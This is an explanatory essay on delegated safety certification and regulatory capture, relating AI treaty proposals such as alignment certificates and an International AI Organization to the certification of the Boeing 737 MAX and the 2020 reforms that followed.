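# Capture and Erosion of Delegated Safety Certification: Lessons for an AI Treaty

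## What is delegated safety certification, and how would an AI treaty use it?

Safety certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product or system meets a safety standard. Airliners, ships and many medical devices need it before they can be used. The body that makes the finding is the certifier, and the company or state seeking the certificate is the applicant. A public authority delegates certification when it transfers some of the work to another body, such as a private firm or a group of the applicant's own employees, but remains answerable for the result. Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would use a similar arrangement for the most powerful AI systems, allowing a developer to build or release one only after a certifier had found it safe.

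The yearly roadworthiness test for cars is a familiar example of delegated certification. Many governments write the test and license commercial garages to carry it out, and the driver chooses the garage and pays for the test. A garage that fails a car for worn brakes may lose the customer to a more lenient one. Capture occurs when a certifier habitually serves the applicant's interests instead of the public's, as a garage does if it routinely passes cars to keep its customers. Erosion is the gradual weakening of a standard or its checks through many small decisions, none of which abolishes it. For example, a tester passes a tyre slightly below the minimum tread, then judges the next tyre against that one. Capture can cause erosion, but so can haste or habit.

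The garage can make two kinds of mistake. If it denies a certificate to a safe car (a false refusal), the angry driver complains the same day. If it certifies an unsafe car (a false pass), the car may hurt a stranger months later, and often nobody connects the crash with the test.

### Why authorities delegate

Authorities delegate mainly because the applicant already has the knowledge and staff, which governments can rarely afford to duplicate. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these considerations into capacity (people and money), competence (expertise) and access (to the information an audit needs). It compares nine mostly American auditing regimes in high-risk industries and finds that public bodies did more of the work themselves where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where the risks were uncertain, where the information was sensitive and where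 checking a firm's claims was expensive. Elsewhere, efficiency mattered more and private auditors took over.

In Stein and colleagues' comparison, aviation has heavy public involvement at every step, from designing the audit to judging the evidence. Yet Boeing's own employees did part of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American regulator, so a regime labelled "public" can still involve a good deal of delegation. Stein and colleagues also did not measure how well each regime worked, so their comparison helps explain who does the auditing but is much less useful for judging its quality.

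The gap between public and private resources in AI is wide. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while American firms invested about $47 billion. They add that a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write standards. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of employees for AI auditing. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that examine a model's internals, and that private auditors do much of the rest under public oversight.

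### Where the idea of capture comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries "as a rule" acquire regulation and operate it mainly for their own benefit. An industry can use the government's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hamper substitute products and fix prices. Stigler expected firms to prefer barriers against rivals over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidies. Industry can win even though voters outnumber it, because each voter loses too little to make the issue worth studying.

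Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. In one test he compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found stricter limits where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. The regulation scholars Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, suggest an innocent explanation, which is that states with long hauls may have been thinly populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there. They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, that political scientists had described it in the 1950s, and that the American deregulation of airlines and trucking a few years after the article fitted his account badly.

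Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter standard, under which capture exists only where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture should offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, demonstrate that regulation shifted away from that interest, and give evidence that the industry worked for the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it. An industry's gain does not prove capture, because it might have come from luck or a regulator's mistake. Carpenter and Moss accept that this test will miss some real cases.

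They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. Later in the same volume, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, but they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

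The firms in Stigler's theory wanted rules that kept competitors out. An applicant for a safety certificate usually wants an easier test, which is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms make rules or enforcement less strict than lawmakers intended or the public interest requires. This resembles erosion, except that firms press for it. Carpenter and Moss also discuss cultural capture, in which a regulator who deals with an industry every day comes to think as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. A leading AI developer might have both motives, welcoming a demanding certificate that smaller rivals cannot afford while pressing for a generous reading of its own results.

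The distinction between weak and strong capture needs care when applied to a treaty, because it compares captured regulation with having no regulation. Suppose that states forbid a class of AI systems until a certifier passes them. Without a certifier, those systems would stay banned. A slight bias toward applicants, which would count as weak capture in an ordinary industry, could therefore leave the public worse off than if nobody could issue certificates.

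### What an alignment certificate would claim

An alignment certificate would be a finding that an AI system reliably pursues the aims its developers and overseers intend, which would allow the developer to build or release it. Reliability is hard to establish because a tester can observe the system only during the test, but the finding has to cover situations that nobody has tried, including ones in which the system has more freedom or power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that anyone could make such a finding today. Training sets the billions of numerical weights that determine a model's behaviour, and no one can tell from these weights how the model would act in circumstances unlike its training. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and any international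 standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead propose a capability cap, which limits computing power or ability whether or not a system is aligned. They would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Setting those limits takes judgement, but checking compliance is mostly measurement, whereas a certifier must use judgement for every certificate. That makes certification more vulnerable to pressure, because it is easier to persuade an expert that some odd test results are harmless than to persuade an inspector that a training run used a tenth of the computation it did.

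### Three ways to organise it

Under direct testing, a treaty body (the international organisation that an agreement sets up) would examine AI systems itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities and whose governing board can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues see several difficulties with this model. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, these inspections verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, so they offer little precedent for examining the leading powers. Security Council referrals are slow and highly political. Inspectors with enough access to judge a frontier system would probably also learn how to build one, which the system's home state would want to prevent.

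Under mutual recognition, each state would certify its own developers, and the others would accept the certificate without a full review of their own. Chinese aviation law, for instance, recognises foreign airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them match or exceed the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Shipping treaties work similarly, with states and private firms issuing the certificates. Recognition saves a great deal of duplicate work, but it also removes a chance to catch a false pass. For electrical equipment, the International Electrotechnical Commission even bars jurisdictions from repeating tests, so that none can make the process more onerous or political, and relies on peer review among the certifying bodies.

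Trager and colleagues worked out the remaining design, jurisdictional certification, in the most detail. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave firms and individual AI systems to national regulators. It would set standards for data centres, AI firms and regulators, then assess whether each state had written those standards into law and could reliably enforce them. One version would require states to license three things:

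- models trained with more than about 10^24 operations;
- the firms that train them;
- data centres above roughly 1,000 specialised chips.

The developer or a third party would assess each proposed model's risks, and the national regulator would decide what to permit. If the standards included alignment, the applicant's own staff, two levels below the treaty body, could be the first to judge whether a particular system met them.

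The proposal borrows from three existing organisations. ICAO audits each state's system for overseeing aviation and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments against ICAO standards and can bar a deficient country's airlines. The International Maritime Organization audits states similarly and has no enforcement powers, but ports may detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, checks whether a state has the required rules and whether its authorities apply them, and puts weak performers on public "black" and "grey" lists.

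Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could withhold chips and other inputs from those jurisdictions. In the talk *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) distinguished a basic version of the proposal, in which states choose whether to impose these restrictions, from a strong one, in which a state must write them into domestic law before it can receive a certificate. Normally, some state has to decide to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will do it. Under the strong version, the penalty would follow automatically, and states would have to organise to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few large markets left, the arrangement could shrink to the basic version or collapse.

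They are encouraged by the record of the institutions they use as models. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. But they say much of the improvement came from national regulators, airlines and airports, so the figures don't show how much ICAO's audits contributed. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but acknowledge that money laundering itself is hard to measure. A treaty body for alignment would similarly risk recording high compliance with its procedures while knowing little about whether AI systems were aligned.

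The designs distribute choice, cost and harm differently. Where a proposal leaves funding open, the entries below follow the common practice of similar bodies.

| Design | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays it | Who gains from a pass | Who bears the harm of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing by a treaty body | Member states, through its governing board | Member states, perhaps with fees from developers | The developer and its home state | The public in all countries the system can affect |
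| National certificates with mutual recognition | The developer's home state, or the developer if the state delegates further | The home state or the developer | The developer and its home state | The same public, most of which had no say in the choice of certifier |
| Jurisdictional certification (IAIO) | Member states choose the IAIO's board; each state chooses its own regulator | Member states fund the IAIO; each state or its developers fund the regulator | The certified state and all its AI firms, through access to markets and chips | The same public, including trading partners that relied on the state's certificate |

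Mutual recognition leaves the verdict least independent of the applicant's home state, which picks the certifier and shares in the gains. The IAIO adds an outside check, but a refusal would have far greater consequences, because it would affect a whole country's AI trade rather than one product. Large states would also help run the organisation. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, partly because such states might otherwise stay out. They observe that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or atomic energy. The IAIO could monitor firms directly, which would make the tester more independent of the applicant, but generally only at the home state's request. Trager and colleagues expect the states with the leading developers to keep that work domestic.

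### The proposals as they stand

Alignment certificates exist only as proposals in the literature so far. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper presented at a July 2026 workshop, Finke (2026) treats such an agreement as hypothetical and notes that the mechanism for relaxing one has received little attention. Most proposals do allow for the limits to end. A public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Scher and colleagues would keep their proposed cap until researchers had solved the critical alignment problems. Someone would have to decide when they had done so, so a treaty that starts with a cap may still need a certifier later.

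Finke considers having the signatories appoint a council of experts, whose approval would be required to raise the computing limits. This comes close to an alignment certificate, although the council would judge the state of the science and not a particular system. It could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent the loss of sovereignty. Or it could judge whether researchers had solved a list of specified problems, such as producing mathematical proofs that a system meets its safety requirements. That is easier to verify but may be further from what the signatories care about. Finke describes this as a general trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, and expects developers to work hard to satisfy whatever condition the treaty contains, regardless of its purpose. Other parties might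 try to keep the limits after they were no longer needed.

Arms control and environmental treaties offer little guidance on when an AI treaty should end. Finke examined agreements including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends setting a fixed period at the outset and creating a new organisation when it starts, which would specify the conditions for safe development by the end of the period. He would let signatories withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and suggests four months' notice. A powerful state that disliked the organisation's conditions, or a later refusal, could threaten to withdraw.

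## How was the Boeing 737 MAX certified?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. By 10 March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained roughly 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. It relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and presentations, which are useful evidence even to a reader who discounts the staff's conclusions as partisan.

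### An old certificate and a promise about training

An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly.

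Boeing applied to amend the 737's existing type certificate rather than seek a new one for the MAX. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative. The FAA can agree to an amendment if it judges that the changes are too limited to require a substantially complete new investigation. It then examines only the changes and whatever they affect.

The changed parts must generally meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies, but the FAA can grant exceptions. Boeing wanted one for the cockpit's warning system, and the FAA granted it. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central display that shows faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In June 2012, a Boeing employee gave a presentation acknowledging that the 737's older alerts would not meet the current rule, and that compliance would add cost, delay and pilot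 training. The plan was to persuade the FAA that compliance was impractical because the expense was out of proportion to the gain in safety. In the presentation, the employee asked for the finance staff's help in structuring "our cost story" and for the support of Boeing's authorized representatives, the employees who were supposed to judge such matters on the FAA's behalf.

Training mattered because airlines already employed thousands of 737 pilots. Boeing promised that these pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee's staff that avoiding this training was a "design objective". Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator sessions. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191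 more, so the potential bill was at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to make new features look familiar to the FAA.

### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, with encouragement from Congress. Under the older arrangement it appointed individual engineers itself. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it had fully in place four years later. The ODA delegates to a company instead of a person, and works roughly as follows:

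1. The FAA authorises the manufacturer to run a certification unit inside the company.
2. The manufacturer appoints employees to the unit as authorized representatives, who make findings on the FAA's behalf. An experienced company such as Boeing does this with little FAA involvement.
3. For each aircraft, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a set of certification plans. The FAA delegates some of these to the unit and retains others for its own engineers.
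4. The manufacturer shows that each part of the design meets the rules. An authorized representative, or an FAA engineer if the FAA has retained the item, decides whether it does.
5. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the type certificate.

The FAA was supposed to delegate only low-risk or well-understood designs, and to stay directly involved with anything new or critical to safety.

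An engineer on Boeing's payroll had a conflict of interest under either arrangement, but the ODA weakened two checks on it. Boeing now chose the representatives, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA had partly wanted this buffer, hoping to reduce queries to its specialists. But in October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international aviation authorities, found that the buffer also kept concerns from reaching the FAA. The House committee quotes the panel as finding that Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the FAA's oversight office only with technical questions about a documented way of showing compliance.

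One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would have made. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The FAA could still dismiss designees, but it seldom did, and the process was slow. In one case, the FAA first had concerns about an engineer's work in 1997, and his appointment ended more than three years later.

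In November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its representatives who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had known of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant issue. The survey recorded perceptions, so it does not show how many of the representatives' findings the pressure changed.

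The amount of delegated work also grew. The joint review put the initial share at about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by an expert panel that the US transportation secretary appointed after the crashes to review the FAA's certification process, gives 35 of 93. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, counted 28 of 87 tasks (about a third) as delegated in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87 per cent) by November 2016. The starting figures differ, perhaps because the reviewers counted at different times or in different units, but all three describe a delegated share that began as a minority and later changed.

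The Special Committee attributes these changes to the FAA's evolving confidence in the design, in the risk analyses and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. That would have been a sensible basis for delegation if the design had been settled, but Boeing was still changing it in 2016. The joint review found that the items the FAA first retained and later delegated included safety documents for new flight-control software.

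### How the software grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some flight conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one, so a single faulty sensor could make the aircraft dive.

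In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, and the House committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

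In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe the software. According to the minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised it as a new function. They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and describe it externally as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. An authorized representative agreed. A Boeing lawyer later told the House committee that the participants had merely agreed to keep the name MCAS. The lawyer left out the plan for external descriptions, which is in the same record and is the important part of the decision.

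Another representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the one-sensor design.

The largest change came in March 2016, when two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. The redesign was meant to meet FAA requirements on how the aircraft behaves near a stall. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House staff could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions. Boeing did not re-evaluate the redesigned system or analyse what would happen if one or several components failed.

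In June 2016 MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the aircraft's trim. An authorized representative asked about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. His colleagues concluded that the software did not really violate any requirement and made minor adjustments. The representative did not take his concerns to the FAA.

Some of Boeing's own leaders were poorly informed about MCAS. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He told House staff that he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on engineers who did not formally report to him. The decisions also look more like erosion than a single plan to deceive. They included choosing a name to avoid attention, deleting a paragraph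 from a manual, and strengthening software that the company had already assessed, and each was small enough to defend on its own.

### Information that never reached the FAA

The certification system failed in three separate ways with MCAS. The most direct failure was that the FAA's specialists lacked important facts. When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it did not update the affected certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. That office learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

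The authorized representatives could have given the FAA the missing information, but no rule specifically required them to pass on concerns. Boeing told the House committee that it had not been required to give the FAA the documents mentioning the ten-second test. The committee's staff accept that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent. This is a serious weakness in the design of the ODA, because the FAA had placed people inside Boeing to see what its own staff could not, but did not require them to report much of what they saw.

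Boeing's handling of a faulty alert is a clearer case of wrongdoing. The alert was supposed to tell MAX pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and, with an authorized representative's consent, planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. The company kept delivering the aircraft, and had delivered about 200 with the defect by the first crash. FAA regulations did not require such an alert, but it was part of the approved design. The FAA's acting head later confirmed that every MAX therefore needed a working one.

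Information also got lost inside the FAA. Test pilots in its Seattle certification office knew about the MCAS redesign because they took part in flight tests it affected, but they did not tell the other offices. The group responsible for pilot training let Boeing delete MCAS from the manual without knowing how much the software had changed. The House staff blame the lack of a central FAA authority over the project. So even if the FAA had delegated less, one office might still have made decisions without facts that another had.

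### Too few people to judge it

Even with better information, the FAA would have struggled to check Boeing's work. The joint review counted 45 employees in the FAA's Boeing office, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 authorized representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. The Inspector General counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers, who also did certification work of their own.

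The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness. The joint review doubted that the office had enough people or experience to judge even the items the FAA had retained. It concluded that the FAA could not independently assess whether Boeing had handled MCAS properly. The shortage also makes the growth in delegation harder to interpret. An FAA engineer might delegate an item because Boeing had earned the agency's trust or because nobody at the agency had time for it, and the figures alone don't show which.

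The FAA had received warnings about this. In November 2011 the Inspector General reported that the ODA had significantly reduced the agency's role in approving the people who acted on its behalf, and that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers in their new enforcement duties. In October 2015 the Inspector General found that the FAA had no comprehensive method for determining how many oversight staff it needed. Inspectors often recorded minor problems such as paperwork errors instead of faults that could disable a critical system. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA and other aviation staff objected to a planned reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. They argued that audits months or years after a finding were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. The unions had an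 interest in protecting jobs, but the MAX soon showed that their concern was justified.

### Specialists who lost the argument

In some other cases, FAA specialists had the information, understood it and objected, but their managers sided with Boeing. The best-documented case on the MAX concerns the cable that controls the rudder. If a jet engine breaks apart, fragments can cut through cables and hydraulic lines. This happened to a DC-10 in 1989, and the crew lost most of their control over the aircraft, which crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. Federal rules require manufacturers to minimise this danger. In 1997 the FAA told Boeing that the agency would reconsider whether the 737's controls had enough protection if the aircraft was given new engines.

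The MAX had new engines. In 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the cable's design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, and the dispute went to a review panel. FAA managers then overruled both the specialists and the panel. In its 1997 paper, the FAA had said it would expect more protection on an aircraft with a new type certificate, so amending the old certificate may have given the managers an argument for their decision.

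The House committee reports a similar dispute over lightning protection on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, in which FAA managers also overruled the agency's technical experts. An earlier disagreement concerned the 787's lithium batteries. According to former FAA engineer Michael Collins, a colleague proposed enclosing them in a steel container, but managers left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which concluded that the aircraft would comply without one. The FAA grounded the 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013 and later required a vented steel container.

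Specialists can ask for more protection than a risk justifies, so managers may have good reasons for overruling them. The specialists were later vindicated on the batteries, but that does not prove they were right about the rudder cable or the lightning protection. Still, a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020 suggests that such disputes were part of a wider problem. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee wrote that industry representatives "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want." Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to respond. Respondents were more positive about their immediate superiors, with 71 per cent saying that their front-line manager supported safety.

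The rudder cable, the lightning protection and the batteries played no part in the MAX crashes, but they are the clearest evidence that the FAA's leaders favoured Boeing. MCAS mainly shows what the agency failed to learn. The two problems need different remedies. A larger staff would not have discovered the ten-second test if nobody had to report it. The rudder specialists already had the facts, so a duty to report would not have helped them.

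### The crashes and the groundings

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it. The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the previous day, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. MCAS had activated four times in response to false readings.

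Neither country had certified the MAX from scratch. Like most states, they had relied on the finding of the manufacturer's home country. Regulators elsewhere tend to follow the FAA's decisions, and *After the Max* (Almond, 2019) describes how the United States earned this trust. The country led the creation of the modern aviation system through the Chicago Convention of 1944, which now has 193 member states. It began auditing other countries' aviation regulators after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, killing 73 people.

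Almond reports that in May 2019, after both crashes, the United States had a score of about 97 per cent for implementing airworthiness standards in the audits run by ICAO, the UN aviation agency. The global average was 79 per cent. A regulator that has approved an unsafe aircraft can still score highly in this kind of audit, because the auditors don't check the aircraft. Trager and colleagues took such audits as a model for their International AI Organization.

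Almond, a lawyer who has advised aviation authorities on several continents, argues that the FAA's oversight of its designees was inconsistent with American obligations under international law when the agency certified the MAX. He draws on earlier investigations that had criticised the FAA's supervision, and thinks the reviews after the crashes support his argument. He recommends closer supervision and technical control of the people companies appoint, better methods for setting staff levels, and stronger enforcement. His claim is a legal opinion, and he cites no court ruling that endorses it, but it matters for mutual recognition because every state that accepts another country's certificates relies on the quality of that country's delegation.

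After the second crash, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did. British authorities turned back aircraft already in the air. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, three days after the crash. Almond writes that the earlier groundings reflected doubts about whether the American system was impartial and free of politics. China had commercial and political reasons to challenge American leadership in aviation, but Britain was a close ally and had much less to gain.

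The grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA approved changes to the design and to pilot training that allowed American airlines to resume flights. European and Chinese authorities did their own reviews before the aircraft returned to service under their jurisdiction. Importing states could therefore refuse an aircraft, even one from the country that dominated the system. Before the crashes, though, they had little reason to refuse one and had no full review of their own to support a refusal.

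### Had Boeing captured the FAA?

The House committee's staff attribute the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. Both could be true, since a captured regulator might write loose rules and then apply them correctly. The House staff similarly argue that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves were inadequate.

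The defence that the MAX complied with the rules is also flawed. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design. The approved MAX design included a working sensor-disagreement alert, but Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft without one.

The Special Committee offered a fuller defence. It judged the certification process effective and recommended adjustments to a system that, in its chairmen's words, had "served us well for decades". It noted that the fatality rate on US air carriers had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. This improvement is poor evidence about the MAX. Both crashes happened in the 2019 financial year, but on foreign airlines, so the US figure leaves out all 346 deaths. The rate also fell because of better training, maintenance and air traffic control, not just certification.

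All the experts interviewed by the Special Committee said that a new type certificate would not have made the MAX safer or brought more rigorous scrutiny. They may have been right about MCAS, because a new certificate would not by itself have required Boeing to share the simulator test. Their answer is less convincing for the aircraft as a whole, because a new certificate would have made it much harder for Boeing to keep the old cockpit alerts, and some experts think a modern display could have reduced the pilots' confusion. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to a Senate committee in June 2020 that the Special Committee's conclusion was "utterly incorrect".

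The two groups also gathered evidence differently. The Special Committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and said its mandate was to gather information, not to find fault. Its interviewees included FAA and Boeing staff who had worked on the MAX. People may speak more freely in such conversations, but they are unlikely to volunteer embarrassing documents. The House staff could request records and had help from whistleblowers, so their evidence on what Boeing knew and failed to pass on is much stronger.

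The joint review is a useful check on both, because the FAA commissioned it and its members included foreign authorities. It supports the House staff's main findings that the FAA delegated too much of the safety-critical work, that its Boeing office was probably too small, and that there were signs of undue pressure on representatives. The panel also criticised the amended certificate, warning that a review focused on what has changed may miss how small changes affect the whole aircraft and its crew. It added that there were no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety standards. Even the Special Committee wanted more attention to the combined effect of successive changes.

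But the joint review proposed remedies for a system in which delegation continues. It recommended that the FAA become more directly involved in safety-critical areas and check whether representatives could speak to its engineers without fear of punishment. The Inspector General's earlier audits also suggest improving delegation rather than ending it, since their complaints were about staffing, training and the targeting of inspections. The audits' dates make it difficult to argue that the ODA's faults became visible only after the crashes.

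Carpenter and Moss's test of capture requires more than bad oversight, and there is some evidence that the industry itself pushed regulation in its own favour. After Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on its certification process, the agency set up an advisory committee. The head of the FAA's transport aircraft directorate co-chaired it with a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. The FAA drew on the committee's recommendations when it expanded the programme. Boeing also sought the exception for the cockpit alerts, and FAA managers sided with Boeing over the rudder cable.

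Other facts count against a simple story of capture. Congress openly supported delegation, and manufacturers had a legitimate interest in quicker decisions. By 2015 the FAA was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, which a fully captured agency would be unlikely to open. Under the settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The FAA also required that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit no longer advocate for the company. Boeing's gross profits exceeded $80 billion while most of the violations took place. *The Washington Post* reported in June 2019 that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the additional penalties.

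This looks like weak capture of the FAA's management. The case for capture is stronger for the authorized representatives, who were also certifiers but repeatedly acted as Boeing employees first on MCAS and the sensor alert. The 2015 settlement shows that the FAA already knew this could happen, yet the following year it kept delegating more of the MAX's certification to them.

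## What became of the reforms that followed the crashes?

On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, a new law required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's procedures manual, with some exceptions. Congress removed that wording through the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), according to the legislative notes on the website CustomsMobile. In the Act, which became law 21 months after the second crash, Congress kept delegation but tried to close many of the gaps that the MAX had exposed.

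### What the 2020 Act changed

Boeing still nominates and pays its authorized representatives, but since January 2022 new representatives have needed the FAA's approval. The agency has 30 days to decide on each nominee and can withdraw its approval at any time. It must also assign its own staff to advise the representatives at large manufacturers, and neither the agency nor the company may stop these advisers and the representatives from talking to each other. These changes remove much of the separation between the representatives and the FAA that had kept concerns about the MAX inside Boeing.

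The Act also limits what the FAA can delegate. If the failure of a design feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must validate the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond, and only then can it delegate the remaining certification work. This rule would have covered MCAS, whose safety depended on pilots reacting within four seconds. It does not apply to tasks the FAA considers routine.

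New disclosure rules fit the MCAS case even more closely. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and about any condition it expects to be catastrophic. It must also report later design changes that affect this information, and the flight manual must describe the system. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to disclose both the ten-second simulator test and the 2016 redesign. The maximum fine is $1 million for each knowing violation, which is small compared with the $200 million or more that Boeing's training promise to Southwest had put at stake. Congress addressed that incentive separately by barring manufacturers from offering buyers rebates tied to pilot training before the FAA has set the training requirements.

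The law bans a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with representatives, but it defines interference narrowly, as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats, or as giving representatives other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. A manager who quietly gives a strict representative a smaller pay rise might escape the ban. Representatives must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA.

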